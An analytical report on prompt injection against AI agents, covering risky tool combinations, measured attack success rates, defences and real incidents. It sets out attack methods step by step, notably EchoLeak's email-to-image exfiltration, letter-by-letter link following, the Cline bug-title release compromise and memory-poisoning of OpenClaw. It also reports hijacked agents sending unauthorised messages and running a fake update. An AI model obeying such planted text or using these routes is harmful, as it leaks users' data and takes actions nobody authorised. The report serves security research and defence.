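The label "chatbot" is a poor guide to an application's risk. The ordinary chat version of Anthropic's Claude, for example, can remember facts from a user's earlier conversations and open web pages, so Willison considers it at risk from the trifecta. Anthropic had anticipated this, and its software prevented the model from composing a web address of its own, which blocked the usual way of sending data out.

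But the software let the model follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a false explanation of why an AI assistant needed to spell out its user's name. The model did so by following one link after another, and Paul could read the name from the sequence of requests. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed this by stopping the tool from following such links. The victim of such an attack is someone having a chat, who may never have thought of the product as an agent.

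One brand can also cover very different products. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work in July 2026 and offers it on the same website as ordinary ChatGPT. The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work has its own browser, apparently unrestricted internet access and 223 registered tools. Willison found that it combined all three parts of the trifecta, and he could not find an explanation from OpenAI of how it defends against prompt injection.

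ChatGPT's restricted setting gives some idea of how far the product has moved from a plain chatbot. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the features that the setting limits or disables, including agent mode, live browsing, images in answers and "deep research", which compiles long reports. Memory stays on because the setting is mainly meant to stop data from leaving. The setting does not affect network access for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Even with the setting on, OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak, partly because of "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

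A developer therefore has to repeat the tests whenever a product gains a feature. For example, if a chatbot with web search gains memory, malicious instructions on any page it reads could reach the private data stored there. The new feature may look like a small convenience, and the team that built the search tool might not hear about it.

### Combinations that no single developer built

Users can also assemble a dangerous agent themselves. Many applications now support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. A user might add connectors for email, company files and the web that may each be reasonable alone but together complete the trifecta.

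The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated this with three ordinary products. Many companies use Zendesk to handle support emails and automatically copy them into Jira, a system for tracking work. A programmer then connects Jira to Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, and asks the agent to look at a ticket. Text from a customer now reaches an agent that can open web pages and read secret keys in the company's code. Cursor called the problem a known issue and recommended that users review each connector and use only those that access trusted content. Willison thought this advice was hard to follow, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. The programmer may not know that strangers can write Jira tickets.

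In his August 2025 talk, Willison complained that MCP "outsources security decisions to our end users", which he did not think was reasonable. Leaving these decisions to users also makes it harder for developers to refuse to build unsafe applications. The developer of an email connector cannot know what else the user will install, and may see no reason to decline to build it.

Sometimes a single developer clearly could have acted. GitHub's official connector had all three ingredients by itself, because it could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes. The connector for Supabase, a database service, also had all three, though Supabase's documentation recommended a read-only setting. That setting removes one way for data to leave, but Willison still considered the risk enormous and wanted much clearer warnings, because a user's other tools may provide another.

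The company whose application runs the tools is best placed to prevent bad combinations, since its software has the complete list of tools. Meta proposes that each tool declare which of properties A, B and C it involves. The application could then allow an action, block it or ask for approval, and the user would not have to keep track of whether all three were present. This depends on honest and accurate declarations. It would also miss an agent that bypasses the labelled tool by writing its own code to contact a service. Stripe's published design, which labels tools in a similar way, had not solved that problem as of March 2026.

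### Whether the tests rule out the most useful products

One objection is that people want agents precisely because a single assistant can read what other people send, draw on its owner's files and act on what it finds. Willison acknowledged this in 2023, when he described the dangerous combination to RedMonk and added, "Unfortunately, that's what we want to build." If nearly every valuable product fails, the tests may seem to measure usefulness as much as danger.

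The tests apply to a particular configuration, though, and a developer can often change it and keep most of the product. Meta gives three examples. A travel assistant can search the web and have access to its user's details if a person confirms each booking and the assistant visits only addresses from trusted sources. A research assistant can browse the web freely from an isolated browser with no access to the user's accounts. A coding agent can change a company's live systems without constant approval if software filters out everything that trusted authors did not write.

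Stripe has taken a similar approach. According to the abstract of *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (2026), a conference talk about the company's agents, many teams feel they must either accept the risk or "hobble their agents". The abstract proposes containment instead, with controls on outgoing connections and human confirmation for some actions. Separate controls are necessary because blocking outside connections will not stop an agent from damaging an internal database, and reviewing changes to that database will not catch a request to an attacker's website.

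The drawbacks are still considerable. Willison thinks external communication is by far the easiest ingredient to restrict without making a system much less useful. Someone who mainly asks ChatGPT about uploaded documents would probably agree after trying Lockdown Mode, but someone who wants it to book a holiday would lose that ability. Human confirmation also has the weaknesses Anthropic's testers exposed, and Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly approve a warning.

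Meta admits that some sought-after products will not fit the Rule of Two cleanly, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody available to approve its actions. The privilege-drop rule can allow some of these. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer customers' account questions overnight. The agent reads untrusted messages, uses private records and sends replies, so the Rule of Two, applied strictly, would require supervision. But if the software verifies each customer's identity, opens only that customer's records in a fresh session and sends the answer only to that customer, an attacker who hijacks the agent gains only a false answer to his own question.

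The same design would not work for a sales manager who wants an overnight agent to read every message, consult the whole customer database and negotiate with the senders. That job requires letting strangers' messages influence what the agent does with other people's information. Under any of the three tests, the manager would have to limit the agent's access or handle the negotiations personally the next morning.

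## How reliable the defences are

Developers who release agents that fail these tests rely on training and filters to stop most attacks. Companies usually report how well this works as an attack success rate, which means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. As in the earlier calculation, *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, succeed at least once with probability

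1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 0.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why real attempts do not follow the formula

In February 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, using screenshots to operate the mouse and keyboard. VentureBeat reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have more than a 78 per cent chance of at least one success after eight tries, and would be practically certain of success long before 200. The measured success rate after 200 tries was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

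Those two percentages would result if attacks succeeded in 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in a similar test of a later model. If this test also used 14, then even without safeguards, attacks failed in three scenarios after 200 attempts at each.

The formula fails because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 99 of 100 applications are immune and that half of all attacks on the other one succeed. The average success rate is 0.5 per cent, so the formula predicts that about 63 of the 100 will break within 200 tries, but only one does. Applying the formula to an average rate overstates how many applications will break, and the error grows as the successes become concentrated in fewer applications.

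Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table compares the second figure with the formula's prediction, for models using extended reasoning and no extra safeguards.

| Model and task | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that worked | Broken scenarios the formula predicts | Scenarios that broke |
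|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | Nearly all of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 126 of 129 | 81 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

About 15 of 2,800 prompt injection attempts against Opus 5 in a graphical interface succeeded, an average of 0.54 per cent. All the successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was about 7.5 per cent. The average therefore understates the risk for products that resemble that scenario and may overstate it for products that resemble the other 13.

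Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts can be more likely to work than earlier ones. But real attackers may get fewer useful tries than testers do. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive because the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios, whereas an outsider usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every try. These obstacles matter less for a product on general sale, because an attacker can practise on a copy.

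### What training, instructions and filters achieve

Developers can mitigate prompt injection in three main ways that work on or around the model. They can train the model to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text, add a warning to the developer's part of the prompt, or run filters, which are usually smaller models that inspect what the agent reads or is about to do.

A written warning is easy to add and can greatly reduce successful attacks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 11 models that anyone can download. The company planted one fixed hostile message in the results of simulated tools. On the harder of its two tests, the message worked between 0 and 45.4 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Reflection AI then added a short policy telling the agent to treat tool results as data and carry on with the user's request. The rate for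 the most vulnerable model, Inkling 1T, fell from 45.4 to 4.6 per cent, with no loss of ordinary usefulness. With the policy in place, the message still worked on GPT-OSS-120B 11.6 per cent of the time.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several mitigations on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. Across five models, attacks worked 58.2 per cent of the time with no defence. Explicit instructions to resist injection reduced this to 14.3 per cent. Two filters designed to catch harmful content in chats reduced it only to about 44 per cent. Paraphrasing the retrieved text before the agent read it lowered the average but made two of the models easier to attack.

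Filters built to stop prompt injection do better. In late 2025 Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. Against Opus 4.5 with no filters, 8.0 per cent of attacks worked. The rate was 7.6 per cent with the company's older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with its improved ones.

The system card for Opus 5 describes filters at two points. Probes inspect each tool result for text that looks like an injected instruction, and in auto mode a classifier also checks the agent's proposed actions, so an attack has to get past both. On the browser test, auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5 per cent to 0.08 per cent, or one success in 1,290 attempts.

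Probes alone had less consistent effects. When Anthropic added them to Opus 4.8 in a graphical interface, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.14 to 5.11 per cent, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from seven to eight out of 14. That rise could be due to chance. Still, a developer who looked only at the share of successful attempts would see an improvement that might make no difference against an attacker who keeps trying.

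A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent does very little. Reflection AI warns that Nemotron 3 Ultra scored well in its comparison partly because it completed few tasks. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4 per cent of the time, but the share of legitimate tasks it finished fell from 75 to 52.6 per cent when attacks were present.

### Results against attackers who adapt

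A serious weakness of most of the figures for warnings and chat filters is that they come from fixed attacks, which nobody had tuned to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection. They beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic cites this paper when it warns that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security".

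*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in testing AI systems by attacking them. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving office tools, programming and graphical interfaces. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's answer to the user. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

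Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack. But the rates may understate how often a careful specialist would succeed, because they average over beginners and experts, and a small number of skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Entrants also had to hide what they had done, which a real thief may not bother to do after taking the data.

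The number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition, so the entrants evidently did not run out of attacks that worked. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and some of the later successes may be earlier attacks with a few words changed. The steady rise is therefore weaker evidence of how many different weaknesses the entrants found.

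INFUSE tests longer jobs, in which an agent works through a command line and may encounter hostile text in files, program output or configuration settings. Nguyen and colleagues ran 56 attacks on up to 40 tasks with 19 models. On average, the attacker influenced what the agent did in 19.6 per cent of runs without defences, according to a model that judged the records. This model tended to miss compromises that human reviewers caught, so the true average may be higher.

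The average includes several small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, that few developers would now choose for an agent, but newer and larger models were not reliably safer. Injections succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of runs, about three times the rate for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 also finished the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs, so many victims would have received what they asked for and had no reason to check further. The lowest rate, 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending cap ended many of its runs early.

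The software around the model made a large difference to whether attacks worked. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets a model issue one command at a time. They then repeated 456 of the successful attacks in two commercial programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and only 22.4 per cent still worked. This is encouraging for users of those products, but nobody rewrote the attacks to suit the new software.

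Reflection AI tested its own model, Beam, against a fixed attack. With the written policy in place, the attack worked 0.3 per cent of the time in one test and never in the other. The company also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Individual attempts seldom worked, but Reflection AI reports that a persistent search could succeed in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different software and different tasks, so comparing the results does not show how much the policy helps. The results do show that a near-zero score against one unchanging message is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps searching.

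### How much the defences have improved

The best models have nonetheless become much harder to hijack. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 129 browser scenarios that it had kept out of training and chosen so that the agent always saw the hostile text. Professional testers made up to ten attacks in each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios, compared with 81 for Opus 4.8, released two months earlier. With auto mode on, none succeeded.

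Gray Swan later built another benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model makers, using 1,130 attacks that had worked on a range of models in 28 new scenarios. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of success against its Opus 5 model, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The figure was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, though it tested its own models without extra safeguards, which if anything put them at a disadvantage.

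These attacks were collected in advance, so the 2.0 per cent does not show what would happen if skilled people spent three weeks attacking Opus 5 itself. When Anthropic published the system card, it was still setting up a programme to pay outsiders for successful attacks on the new model.

OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, is another kind of progress because it finds weaknesses that the company can fix before release. But it far outperforms human testers, which suggests that competitions between people understate what a well-equipped attacker could do. A criminal group may eventually have a similar tool.

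Irarrázaval's contest, in which an OpenClaw assistant withstood 6,000 hostile emails, is the most encouraging result from outside the companies. The earlier estimate that fewer than one in 2,000 attacks would succeed counted every email as a separate trial. But people tend to repeat their own ideas, and counting each of the roughly 2,000 entrants as one trial raises the upper limit to about one in 670. Both figures apply to one assistant guarding one secret. An assistant that also had to answer strangers' questions and carry out some of their requests would have a harder job than one that could safely ignore them.

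A newer or more capable model is not always safer. Without safeguards, attacks in the browser test worked 29.7 per cent of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but only 0.93 per cent of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A developer who switches to either model cannot assume the July results for Opus 5 still apply.

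### What a zero shows

The browser test recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but at the 95 per cent confidence level that result is compatible with a defence that fails in up to about 2.3 per cent of scenarios, or one in 43. If the true failure rate were 2.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would be (1 − 0.023)¹²⁹, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore does not support a conclusion as strong as the headline on the technology news site The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

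By this measure the test does not establish even 99 per cent protection, which Willison called a failing grade. Anthropic would have needed about 300 scenarios with no successful attacks to establish that, and about 3,000 to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, but the test is too small to tell.

Successful attempts cluster in particular scenarios, so counting all 1,290 attempts as separate evidence would wrongly make the limit ten times lower. When Opus 5 ran without safeguards, more than two in five attempts worked across 11 scenarios, and none worked in the other 118. Ten failed attempts in one scenario are therefore weak evidence about another. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no successful attempts against them with auto mode on, but they faced the same 129 scenarios, so their results do not enlarge the sample.

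The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of the situations the agent will meet, but attackers look for situations the testers left out. The limit of 2.3 per cent therefore holds only for scenarios like the ones Anthropic tested, and no statistical method can extend it to a new type of attack.

Perfect scores have not always held up in later tests. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment in February. By July, Anthropic was using a coding test in which the attacker had trained on earlier models, and the attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. Both the models and the tests differ, so these results don't prove that Opus 4.6 was weak, but they suggest that a perfect score depends on the test as well as the model.

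### Claims that an agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that some attacks will always be possible against a fully autonomous agent, because the agent must act on claims it cannot check. Better tests and larger samples would not solve this problem.

An email might ask for a travel refund and say that the department head has approved it. Nothing in the email is suspicious in itself, so a defence that looks for hidden instructions would find none. Whether a useful assistant should act on the email depends on whether the department head really approved the refund.

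Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, from sharing information to taking actions. In her theory, sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting, which depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a laboratory may properly send a patient's test results to her doctor but not to her employer. An attacker who can lie convincingly about any of the five elements can make an improper action look proper.

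The proof compares a case where the department head has approved the refund with one where the sender made the approval up. The agent receives the same email in both cases, and any checks it can run give the same results, so it must pay with the same probability, *q*, in both. It therefore pays the attacker with probability *q* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *q*. The probabilities of these two errors always add up to 1, so a developer can reduce one only by increasing the other.

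Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof concerns a pair of situations that the agent cannot tell apart. They acknowledge that it does not show such pairs will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify. A company could use cryptographic signatures to confirm who sent a message, have the agent consult the user, or connect the agent to the company's records. They also make a broader claim, which they argue only informally, that attackers can always invent a context the available checks do not cover. This is plausible for an assistant that handles all of someone's correspondence, but much less so for one that only books hotels.

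Strict design limits are still subject to the trade-off. CaMeL's guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, but a system that prevents emails from influencing its actions will also ignore a genuine approval sent by email. CaMeL's developers have in effect chosen a *q* of zero for the actions their policies block, so honest senders cannot trigger those actions either.

### What the experiments add

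Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the idea on an email assistant that could send messages. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. Only one email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter performed close to chance at telling the emails apart, partly because the filter is designed to detect the typical language of injections and receives only the email, not what the user has authorised.

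Training did not help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model sent unauthorised replies to about half of the emails, and a version that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection replied to more than 85 per cent. The trained version also warned the user about 54.6 per cent of a set of known injections, compared with 89.8 per cent for the ordinary model. Training against one kind of attack apparently did not improve the model's ability to distinguish who could authorise an action.

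The researchers then had a second model improve the attacks in 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The original emails had worked in only one of these. For each scenario, the attacking model had three separate runs of up to 15 tries. It could read the assistant's instructions and got feedback after every failure. It succeeded in 96.7 per cent of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best of its emails also worked, unchanged, 63.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

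The rise from under 1 per cent to 96.7 per cent is the clearest evidence in this literature against trusting a fixed test. The higher figure may overstate the danger, because an attack counted as a success if the assistant sent an email its user had not asked for, even a harmless acknowledgement. The test also left out Anthropic's probes and auto mode, and it predated Opus 5.

The experiment is also weaker evidence of impossibility than the paper's title suggests. The proof concerns cases where the necessary information is missing, but that information was available in the experiment. In the successful attacks, the assistant typically treated a sender's claims about the user's wishes as an instruction from the user, even though the software had identified the text as coming from an email. Since the user had asked only for a summary, a developer could have stopped every one of these attacks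 by withholding the tool for sending messages until the user asked for a reply.

Some failures occurred without an attacker. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email combined a permitted task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. Telling the assistant explicitly that outside messages needed approval cut these rates to 12 per cent and zero respectively. Users can evidently prevent many mistakes by stating limits, though few people think to list everything an assistant should not do.

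### Whether people are any better

The proof applies to people as well as to language models. A clerk in the accounts department who receives the same email, and cannot check it, faces the same choice between paying a fraudster and turning away a colleague. The proof is therefore no more a reason to refuse to build email assistants than it is a reason not to employ clerks.

People have advantages that the proof leaves out. A clerk can phone the department head or leave the request until the next day, and she may remember that the department head is on holiday. In the proof's terms, she can verify more claims, so fewer situations look identical to her. Her employer can give an AI assistant some of these advantages by letting it look up approvals and postpone doubtful requests. An assistant with access to complete records might check more claims than a busy clerk does.

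Language models can also mistake where a text comes from, which most clerks rarely do. A clerk may wrongly believe a letter that quotes her manager, but she will rarely confuse reading the letter with hearing the manager speak. Ye and colleagues showed that a text's style could influence a model more than the tag identifying its source. Attack success rates measure this weakness together with the general problem of unverifiable claims. Training can reduce the weakness, and the fall in success rates during 2026 suggests that it has.

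A developer has to decide which claims an AI assistant may act on without proof. An email saying that a refund has been approved is easy to handle if the company keeps its approvals in a database, because the assistant can look there and disregard the email. An email saying that an important client will leave unless somebody confirms a meeting today is harder, since no record may exist. The assistant's owner can let it confirm such meetings and accept that strangers will sometimes exploit this, or she can insist on being asked first and occasionally lose a client. She would face the same decision with a human assistant.

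## The harm so far

In late 2023 Willison knew of nobody who had lost money to a prompt injection. Three years later there are confirmed victims, but those in the best-documented case suffered little damage, far short of the disaster he had expected.

News reports can make the record of harm look worse than it is, because they often count demonstrations and failed attempts together with actual harm. A researcher may hijack an assistant in her own test account, a website owner may hide a malicious instruction on a page that no agent ever opens, and a criminal may steal somebody's files. Only the theft is harm, although the other two help show how likely a theft is.

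### Flaws that researchers found first

By June 2025 Willison could list 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated the attack, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route that data took out of the product, which left the model as easy to fool as before.

One of the most serious was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the public catalogue of software flaws lists as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a single email could make it leak them:

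1. The attacker sends an employee a message that reads like advice to a human colleague. It never mentions Copilot or AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot searches for relevant material and puts the attacker's email into the prompt alongside internal documents. The attacker can improve the odds by covering many likely topics in one long email.
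3. Following the email's instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and adds it to the address of an image.
4. Copilot's software normally removes links and images that point outside the company, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved addresses, so the attacker uses the Teams address that forwards requests to other sites.

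The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers before Aim Labs published the details in June 2025. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. It had an interest in saying so, but it was also in the best position to check because it ran the servers.

EchoLeak shows that the design limits engineers rely on can fail. The link remover and the list of approved addresses were both ordinary software, and both contained mistakes. Microsoft could fix those mistakes permanently, but nobody can list every phrasing that will get an email past a filter.

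Researchers were still finding such flaws a year later. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four pieces of research that appeared within about ten days in July 2026. In the first, the company Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension with access to Claude's website could exploit Anthropic's Chrome extension. Anthropic's extension waited for the user to click before running one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, but it never checked that the click was real, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code.

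Anthropic had already limited outside extensions to those fixed tasks in May, after an earlier flaw. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic had not patched the forged-click flaw by 14 July. Users on the default setting at the time would still see a request for approval, but the task ran silently for those who had chosen "Act without asking".

The second team used an email to plant false memories in a personal assistant. The attacker sends one message and gets no feedback, and the assistant saves a false fact or preference without telling its owner. Against OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, this worked in 49 of 56 test cases. Of the other two studies, one concerned a tampered model that anyone could download, and the other counted changes to the connectors that link agents to outside services.

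Only the email attack was a prompt injection in the strict sense. The forged click exploited an ordinary programming error, which Anthropic could fix by checking where clicks come from. A tampered model is dangerous even before it reads any untrusted text. Refusing to build an assistant would avoid all these problems, but a perfect defence against prompt injection would prevent only the email attack.

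In August the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on several browser agents. SecurityWeek reports that a single comment planted in a thread on X could hijack ChatGPT Atlas while it carried out a harmless request, and that Zenity's techniques could lead to account takeovers and unauthorised Amazon purchases. *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, describes the flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property", although the attacks were researchers' experiments. Counting such entries as harm would include thefts that never took place.

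### Hostile text on the web and in company traffic

*AI threats in the wild*, which Google published in April 2026, describes a search for real attacks in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers first looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", then had Google's Gemini model judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and finally checked the results by hand. The phrase matches alone would have been useless as a measure of attacks, because most came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

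Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI systems away. One injection was meant to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of crude attempts to steal data. It also found several commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, but thought they were unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

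The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying page counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and it contains no private email, where an attacker could target a particular person.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a separate scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, or roughly one in 78,000. About 70 per cent were in parts of the page that human visitors never see. At that rate, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across an injection about every two years, and it would often be a joke or an advertisement. But agents do not browse at random, and attackers can put their text where agents are likely to look.

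Respectable businesses plant some of these instructions. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Check Point puts the total at 50 cases from 31 companies. Nobody has measured how much this harmed people who later asked their assistants for recommendations, and a victim would probably never learn that the instruction had influenced her choice of supplier.

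Other injections have plainly criminal aims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes live examples that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026. They were aimed at fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys programs use to log in to services. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that another security company, Zscaler, found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such a page is evidence of an attempt, but nobody loses money unless an agent that can make payments visits the page and obeys it. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani considers a browser agent that can only summarise pages "low-risk".

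Evidence from company traffic is more alarming but weaker. Check Point, which sells security products, monitors the prompts its customers' AI applications handle. Its detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of everything it observed, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Agents tend to process long blocks of outside text, so Check Point reads the rise as a sign that indirect prompt injection has become a practical threat.

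Length is a poor guide to who wrote a prompt, so that guess is reasonable but uncertain. A user may paste in a long jailbreak, and an employee may give an assistant a security report full of sample attacks. Google's search showed how easily such samples can outnumber real attacks. A detection also does not mean that an attack worked, or even that it would have worked without Check Point's filter. The company's detection rate in May was several hundred times the rate in the scan of web addresses, which suggests that the two figures measure quite different things.

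Criminals have begun advertising tools for attacking AI agents. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found them on offer from about $150 a month. The advertisements do not prove that the tools work or that anyone buys them. Check Point notes that an earlier market for criminal chatbots, such as WormGPT, declined after customers found them technically weak.

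### Cline and OpenClaw

The best-documented attack with real victims began with a bot that sorted bug reports for Cline, a programming agent that developers install on their own computers. Anyone could file a report on Cline's GitHub page. The company had set up the bot, which was based on Anthropic's Claude, to read and handle new reports, and it could also run commands.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, worked out how a stranger could use the title of a bug report to compromise Cline's releases. Hostile text in the title would cause the assistant to install a package containing the attacker's code. That code could alter files in a temporary store shared with the system that published new versions of Cline. When that system next ran, it would load the altered files and give the attacker the credential needed to publish under Cline's name.

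Khan made this public on 9 February 2026, after trying to reach the company privately. Cline removed the assistant quickly but failed to cancel the right credential. On 17 February somebody used that credential to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program, with an extra instruction that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and people or automated systems downloaded it about 4,000 times. Khan concluded that another person had found his test code and used it against Cline.

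The damage was slight because OpenClaw is legitimate software that users could remove. But whoever published that version could have included password-stealing software instead, so the attacker's choice limited the damage more than any safeguard did. The victims had not hijacked or misused an agent, and they had never agreed to let Cline's bug-sorting assistant run commands on a stranger's suggestion.

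This case strongly supports the engineers who want strict design limits. An assistant that sorts bug reports needs to choose a few labels from a list, and Cline would have lost little by building one with no ability to run commands and no connection to the company's release system. Willison would have had no reason to oppose such an assistant either, because a successful injection could only have made it mislabel a bug.

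OpenClaw's own users have also been harmed, but largely by attacks other than prompt injection. Users can download extra abilities, called skills, from an online store. According to Check Point Research, criminals added 44 malicious skills in a campaign known as ClawHavoc, and users downloaded them more than 12,500 times. Each download secretly installed a program that stole login details. This was ordinary malware, and it would have worked just as well if OpenClaw's model could perfectly distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's.

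Check Point also got an OpenClaw agent to attack its host. A user with no special privileges sent the agent a series of ordinary messages on the chat service Discord, filling its long-term memory with notes that made it trust him. Eventually it ran a false "system update" that gave him control of the computer. It had refused the same command before he altered its memory. Like EchoLeak but unlike ClawHavoc, this was a demonstration.

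In the biggest AI-related break-in that Check Point describes, a criminal breached several Mexican government agencies with the help of a programming agent he had jailbroken. He put hacking instructions in a file that the agent read at the start of every session, so that it would keep helping him. The breach harmed a great many people, but it was not a prompt injection either, and developers would not have prevented it by refusing to build email assistants.

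Since 2023, prompt injection has probably led to the compromise of a real product with thousands of downloads. None of these sources gives a figure for money lost to prompt injection itself, and a larger theft may have gone largely unnoticed.

### Why the count may mislead

Thefts of this kind are hard to detect. In EchoLeak, the employee would have received an answer to her question, and the only sign of the theft would have been an odd request from her browser. If the thief used a stolen password three months later, nobody would have much reason to connect that with an earlier email summary. Victims who do work out what happened may prefer not to make it public.

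In most of the attacks Check Point investigated in which criminals used AI, the attackers' own mistakes or the AI company's monitoring, rather than the victims' security systems, revealed that AI was involved. Those attackers used AI as a tool and did not hijack the victim's assistant, but a company that fails to notice an AI system breaking in may well fail to notice its own assistant sending files out.

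The early record also comes from a period when few people used agents worth attacking. Anthropic's browser extension had only 1,000 testers in August 2025, and the company advised them to keep it away from sensitive sites. Google says attackers used to regard indirect prompt injection as exotic and difficult, and hijacked systems often could not reliably carry out harmful actions. It expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and criminals use their own agents to reduce the cost of attacking.

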